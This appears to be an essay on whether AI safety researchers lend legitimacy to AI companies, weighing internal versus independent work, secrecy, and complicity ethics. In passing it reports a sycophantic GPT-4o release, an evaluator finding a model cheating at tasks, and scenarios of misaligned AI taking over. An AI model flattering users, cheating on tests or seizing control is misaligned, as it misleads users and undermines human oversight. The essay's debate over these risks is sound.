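Biddle and colleagues suggest looking at power instead of motives. They say an ethics office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the rest of the organisation, would be hard to replace, and is so central that removing it would cause serious disruption. Anthropic's safeguards team seems to meet these criteria, since the company says it couldn't release Fable 5 until the classifiers were ready. Some expert testers at OpenAI had much less power. They thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

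The test has a weakness when the research is commercially useful. A company may depend on its safety team to launch products, yet the team may still be unable to stop a launch the company wants. Outsiders deciding how far to trust a developer would learn more from a case where it gave up something valuable. Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is a good candidate, since the company may have lost the position that ChatGPT has held ever since. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for the decision, but one participant in the discussion said he would like somebody with less at stake to confirm Amodei's account of it.

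## Can a safety researcher avoid lending that legitimacy?

In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic concedes to Ngo that it is basically inevitable that progress in alignment will speed up the commercialisation of AI, and so its capabilities too. He adds that he makes career decisions much as Christiano did, and ought to stop doing so if that approach has made the world worse.

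He doesn't think anyone has shown that it has. He points out that AI could be in a much worse state. Today's models could do a great deal of damage, but mostly they don't. They could have reasoned in a form nobody can read, but they produce ordinary language that roughly describes their reasoning. They could have been superb at making money but useless for investigating the misbehaviour of other AI systems. Marks gives earlier safety work some of the credit. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he puts most of it down to luck.

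Marks's concession is about commercial usefulness, which is not the same as legitimation. A training method improves a chatbot equally well whoever invented it. Legitimation also depends on where the inventor works and what she says in public, because people judge a company partly by who is willing to join it. A researcher can therefore have one effect without the other:

| | She works for an AI company | She works elsewhere |
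|---|---|---|
| Her research improves products | She helps the company's sales and lends it her name | She helps the sales of any company that adopts her method, but vouches for none of them |
| Her research has no product use | She does nothing for sales, but still lends the company her name | She does neither |

Doing pure research inside a company may not keep a researcher from lending it legitimacy. A theorist on the payroll may even lend it more than a colleague who builds classifiers, because paying for research that earns nothing is better evidence that the company cares about safety.

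### Choosing problems with no product use

Ngo now works mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. He hopes it will one day help align ordinary neural networks, but companies can't yet use it in their chatbots. Since few executives understand the field's problems, an extra researcher probably makes more difference there than on problems they do understand.

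Marks thinks Ngo's approach is bad for science. Questions about alignment lead to questions about capabilities and back again, so a researcher who won't ask anything that might make AI more capable will often have to abandon a line of research partway through. She will also be tempted to skip simple methods. Suppose she trains two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge and gets better answers than an untrained model gives. The improvement might come from the debating, or just from the human judgements used in training. To find out, she needs to compare her system with one trained on the same judgements without debate, which is plain RLHF. For this reason, Marks thinks Christiano was right to start with RLHF. Marks also values practical applications because they help distinguish real insights from intellectual fads.

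Ngo replies that he doesn't want to forbid any questions. He wants researchers to study what puzzles them, as Darwin studied birds and beetles, instead of asking only whether a technique works. He thinks they could learn a great deal about debate that they would never discover by comparing scores.

Marks's point about simple methods is a good reason for someone to have built RLHF in a laboratory, but a weaker reason for OpenAI to have trained InstructGPT on its customers' requests, because a method can serve as a scientific comparison without being sold.

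Their choice also leaves theorists less well known. One participant searched YouTube for Ngo and found many talks and podcasts, but a search for Scott Garrabrant, a leading researcher in agent foundations, turned up only a couple of presentations. Others attributed the difference more to how technical Garrabrant's work is than to where he has worked. Habryka said he would much rather invite Garrabrant than a former AI company employee to a private retreat.

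A theorist also can't be sure that her work will stay useless to companies. Ngo is somewhat worried that Christiano's current theoretical research could lead to engineering work that makes models more capable, as his earlier ideas about supervision did.

Andrew Critch, who has followed debates about existential risk for some fifteen years, argues that researchers should stop looking for a field that is safe in itself. He thinks no technical advance has a fixed value for humanity, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. A model that faithfully obeys its users will help them build a dangerous AI system if they ask, and a truthful model will answer their questions about how to do it. Tools for understanding the inside of a model help developers improve it faster. Critch isn't against any of this research, and he was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 so quickly.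 But he wants technical researchers to work out explicitly how companies, governments and others will use their ideas. He also warns that large alliances recruit people by blurring the differences between things they value, such as "alignment", "security" and the survival of humanity.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence. A system that doesn't share its makers' goals may take over, while one that does gives its makers enormous power, which they may use to take over themselves. The two philosophers think researchers could in principle reduce the risk from misaligned systems without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more likely. Krueger sees a related choice between systems that obey their developers, which would concentrate power in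 very few hands, and systems that obey their users, which might produce something like anarchy.

Critch's argument counts against both complacency and the claim that lending legitimacy is "unavoidable." If the effects of a piece of research depend on who receives it, a researcher can change them by changing employers or choosing whom to tell.

### Working outside the companies

Marks recommends several independent organisations, including METR, Redwood Research and Transluce, as well as the American and British governments' AI institutes. He thinks working at any of them is substantially better for the world than speeding up one's favourite AI developer. He says the same of safety teams inside companies, but thinks it plausible that some of their members should leave for the outside organisations. Another participant thinks most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do a lot more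 good as independent or government evaluators.

An outside evaluator can publish bad news, as METR did about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator still confers legitimacy, perhaps more than an employee does, because a favourable report from outsiders is more convincing than a company's praise of itself. But the company has to earn that report, as it would a regulator's approval. The main drawback is that the evaluator depends on the company for access. Apollo Research could study unreleased versions of o3 only because OpenAI allowed it to, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

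Marks thinks the hope of influencing a company is a weak reason to stay there. He expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI does more of the research. He has also found Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments, so he doesn't think the company needs more pressure from staff. He adds that if the leaders have fooled him about this, they will probably fool the next recruit too.

He also thinks safety researchers are easier to replace in some jobs than in others. A company can move researchers with no special interest in safety to alignment work on its current products. Suppose it needs ten people to stop its next model from cheating at programming tasks. If four safety researchers volunteer, the company has to move only six others, which leaves four more people to work on making the model more capable. The volunteers may therefore add less to safety than they think, and more to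 capabilities.

Marks sees reasons for safety researchers to do some product work. They may notice simple improvements that others miss, such as making training tasks harder to cheat at. They also learn how real models behave and get the practice they would need to install a new safeguard quickly. He suggests that people who are good at both safety research and product work should alternate between them. That seems sensible for someone already at an AI company, but it is a weaker reason to join one.

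### Secrecy and openness

A researcher can also keep her results to herself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, at one point made its research private by default because it feared helping others build more capable AI. According to Ngo, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) more than a year before it became widespread, but kept it quiet for the same reason. The member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team who objected to WebGPT had also urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, not to publicise the technique. He now doubts that this made much difference and isn't sure he would do it again.

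Secrecy makes most sense for an idea that others will need to discover anyway to build powerful AI. The world loses little if a wrong idea stays secret. If the idea is right, someone else will eventually publish it, and the researcher who kept it secret can then release the safety work she has built on it.

But nobody else can check or extend secret research, which is why Marks thinks secrecy holds science back. Outsiders also cannot judge a researcher's restraint, because they cannot tell whether the unpublished work contains dangerous discoveries or mistakes.

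A company that keeps a result secret can still use it in its own products, so secrecy only helps that company beat its competitors. Marks therefore uses publication to test his own motives. If he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his work, he probably isn't doing it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, which may be a bad sign. Some of the work is too routine to be worth writing up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would make any model more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the race or who worry about helping rivals speed up. Ngo thinks these difficulties come from the kind of work Marks has chosen.

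When a company allows publication, no single firm keeps the advantage, but the whole industry can still grow. OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT and Anthropic published its work on Constitutional AI, and both methods became part of how the industry makes chatbots. A good paper also advertises the company whose name is on it. Marks would like governments to require AI companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research that they make public. The requirement would slow the companies down and produce more safety research, but no researcher can bring it about alone.

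### Joining and criticising

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried harder than most to join an AI company without endorsing it. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, before leaving in 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimates a more than ten per cent chance that the kind of technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic itself might cause the disaster, that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

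He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. A leading company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as showing how its own models misbehave or setting an example of careful testing. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also warns against relying on the company to do good things that would badly damage its business.

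He partly accepts another objection to his particular job, which is that the greatest danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. But he answers that obedient models could also do terrible things if their instructions were careless, that the line between obeying and disobeying is often blurred, and that the document giving those instructions also affects how easily powerful people can misuse AI.

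Carlsmith knew that some people would take his move as a reason to trust Anthropic too much. He thinks some of this may be inevitable, and he wrote the essay partly to limit it. He also agreed with the company in advance on what he could publish. He needs its approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise publish what he likes about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

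Somebody who reads the whole essay will probably trust Anthropic less than somebody who has heard only that a respected philosopher now works there. But far more people will hear the news than read an essay of several thousand words. Anthropic may also gain from employing a critic, because it looks like a company that tolerates dissent. Carlsmith's criticism is still useful, since journalists and officials can quote it against the company. But it only reduces the legitimacy he lends, and he doesn't promise to speak up every time he disagrees. One reader thought the essay made a complete case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently.

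In public, Marks tries to stick to technical questions he knows about and avoids denouncing or cheering for groups, so that readers can take his words at face value. He gives a fair account of the case against this approach. By working under the name "AI safety", he may make that name more respectable, and companies can then use it to recruit people for jobs he considers harmful. On this argument, he should publicly disown the label. He thinks the argument makes a lot of sense, but also that people are too fond of disputes about groups and labels.

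His policy has the same drawback as Christiano's silence at OpenAI, since outsiders can't tell whether he approves of his employer. Ngo considers the label secondary. He cares more about whether someone decides what is good for the world using reasoning that money and status can easily distort.

### Refusing the work

A safety researcher can most reliably avoid lending an AI company legitimacy by not working for it or with it. Many people do this, so legitimation is avoidable in the literal sense. Jan Kulveit's experience suggests why more researchers don't choose this option.

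In early 2023, Kulveit's group in Prague discussed at a retreat why language models were bad at long tasks. They considered giving models a scratchpad for thinking and "harnesses", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on with its theoretical research. It got almost no credit for this. Kulveit believes that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money. Its funding has improved since the start of 2026, but he still thinks it is hard to reward people for things they didn't do.

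He makes the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people in AI safety admire for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. If Kokotajlo had been even more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. The people best known in the field for their integrity are therefore mostly people who first took jobs at AI companies.

One participant replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but would much rather not die. Kulveit can believe that of him and of perhaps a few dozen others he knows. He doubts most people can keep turning down money and status for years without strain, and he would rather change the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice. Ngo is willing to accept a smaller community made up of people who can. He thinks groups that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run.

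One participant suggested that a researcher could publish a hash of a dangerous idea, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. Once others had discovered the idea, she could release the original, and anyone could check that it produced the same code. Another participant had considered doing this but decided it wasn't worth the trouble, because proving that she had a good version of the idea would mean writing it up properly and perhaps running experiments, for something she didn't intend to use. A third suggestion was to stop trying to reward restraint and keep better account of the harm people do, much as a government might tax pollution. That would at least deal with things that had happened, but somebody would have to estimate the harm, and Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on it even for ChatGPT.

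Refusal also affects who builds AI. Ngo advises people to decide as if they were choosing for many others like them, which would make them less willing to join an unethical organisation in order to reduce its harm. Another participant noticed that the same test can support joining. If everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, only people who don't worry would be building it, though there would be fewer of them and they would probably be slower. A single refusal has little effect on a large company's speed or culture, but a mass refusal would change both, and nobody in the discussion had a good way of telling which change would matter more.

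### The medic and the weapons engineer

Ngo compares the AI race to the years before the First World War, when each government had sensible-sounding reasons to arm. He finds that many of the people who made the crucial decisions about AI were working in the name of safety.

Marks thinks the comparison works best against people who want their own side to win. He offers two other comparisons. A medic may wish the war would stop and still treat the wounded. An engineer may design more accurate weapons in the hope of killing fewer civilians, knowing that accuracy also makes the army better at fighting. Marks says the engineer's position feels closer to AI safety today, and Ngo agrees that it fits Marks's own work.

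The medic and the engineer differ in how much their work encourages the fighting. A general may well order an air strike because he has an accurate bomb, but hardly any general starts a battle because he has good medics. As with the invented chatbot, the total harm from a more accurate bomb depends on how much its use increases, which the engineer doesn't control. If she cuts the civilian deaths per strike from ten to four, but the army carries out more than two and a half times as many strikes because each one looks more acceptable, more civilians die than before.

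By this standard, the researchers who built Fable 5's classifiers resemble the engineer, because Anthropic made Fable 5's release depend on their work. Someone who repairs a hospital's software after an attack is more like the medic. Neither comparison fits exactly, since a chatbot isn't a weapon and most of its users get some benefit from it.

Ngo adds a story about a whole movement. In 1905, people who foresee a terrible war talk about it so vividly that governments set up new weapons laboratories, where some of the movement's leaders go to work on targeting. Their weapons are so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and targeting becomes the normal career for anyone who wants to prevent the war. Each engineer can still say that her improvements spare civilians. But members of the movement can no longer tell who is sincere and who is rationalising or lying,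 so, Ngo says, they can't act together to prevent anything.

Unlike engineers who build more accurate bombs, which do nothing to prevent the next war, alignment researchers can argue that their work may help prevent a future disaster. Marks hopes that each generation of AI can help to make the next one safe. Each generation must not take over, and it must be capable and honest enough to help researchers ensure that its successor meets the same conditions. Small improvements in today's models then matter a great deal, because later steps depend on them. Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so the plan will appear to be working until it fails. Much of the work inside companies is worth its side effects if Marks is right about the plan, but if Ngo is right, that work improves the companies' products without making a takeover less likely.

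### When is it right to contribute to a wrong?

Philosophers call it complicity when someone contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that such a contribution is always wrong in itself, but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. According to Hugo Slim's (2014) review, the book starts from the ethics of humanitarian work, and Chiara Lepora is a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Slim acknowledges that critics regularly accuse aid workers of prolonging wars and legitimising vicious regimes.

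Even medics can be complicit. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of its leaders settled among the refugees in camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire. The Security Distillery's *Doctors with dilemmas* describes how militias threatened or killed refugees who wanted to go home, and killed others whom they suspected of being Tutsi or accused of spying, sometimes in front of MSF's staff. The camps allowed these leaders to extend their control. MSF's teams argued about the effects of their work. They tried to reach women and children directly and to concentrate on food and water. Some other agencies didn't believe that anyone was diverting aid. Calain admits in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* that newcomers may find it disconcerting to see humanitarian work used as an example of complicity.

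*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarizes the pair's scheme, which sorts people into four groups. The first look shady but contribute nothing to the harm. The second contribute but don't deserve blame, for instance because someone forced them to. The third contribute and deserve blame in varying degrees, and the fourth are full partners in the wrong. A contributor's blame depends on whether she knew what she was contributing to and that it was wrong, how freely she acted, how essential her contribution was, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

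To apply to AI, the scheme first requires an actual wrong. Someone who thinks Anthropic is right to build powerful AI sees no wrong to be complicit in. Carlsmith's position is harder to classify. He thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence yet, but he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down while others carry on. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, so he can't consistently accuse researchers of complicity in that. He mostly accuses them of fooling themselves instead.

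If their work contributes to a wrong, safety researchers can't claim that they didn't know or had no choice. They know the argument that their work speeds up AI, and they could easily find other jobs. They can more plausibly say that they don't share the company's purpose, though owning equity in it weakens this defence. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. Saying so could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith recognises the risk and plans to keep his spending low enough that he could leave, or see his shares lose their value, without hardship.

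The requirement that there be no other way to achieve the good is the hardest to meet, and it is harder in some jobs than in others. Carlsmith has a fair claim to meet it, because nobody outside Anthropic can write the document that governs Claude. Someone who tests models for deception may be able to do the same work at an independent evaluator. Someone who makes the next model more polite probably can't meet the requirement if, as Marks says, the company could move an ordinary researcher to the job.

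That last researcher might answer that she contributes little to the harm because she is so easy to replace, but the same reasoning implies that she contributes little to the good. One participant in the discussion complained of "accounting fraud" by people who take credit for good that wouldn't have happened without them but excuse the harm they do because somebody else would have done it.

On Lepora and Goodin's view, even a justified contribution is a wrong, so the person who makes it has reason to keep looking for a way to stop. Slim says Lepora and Goodin hope that organisations will notice their complicity before they cross an important threshold and find it hard to turn back. As a practical step, Ngo suggests that people who make complicated decisions should say publicly which beliefs those decisions depend on, and later admit it if the beliefs turn out to be false or they change their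 minds.

Ngo thinks this would have helped at Anthropic. If Amodei had publicly discussed his intention not to push AI capabilities forward, employees and outsiders could have reacted when the company began to do so. Ngo says no employee publicly resigned over the change. Carlsmith is more forgiving. There is some evidence that early investors believed the company had made a commitment, and he would think badly of a broken promise, but he doesn't think Anthropic broke one if it was sincerely reluctant and later changed course. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, though he doesn't say how anyone would recognise it. He wishes he were more confident that the company would drop out then.
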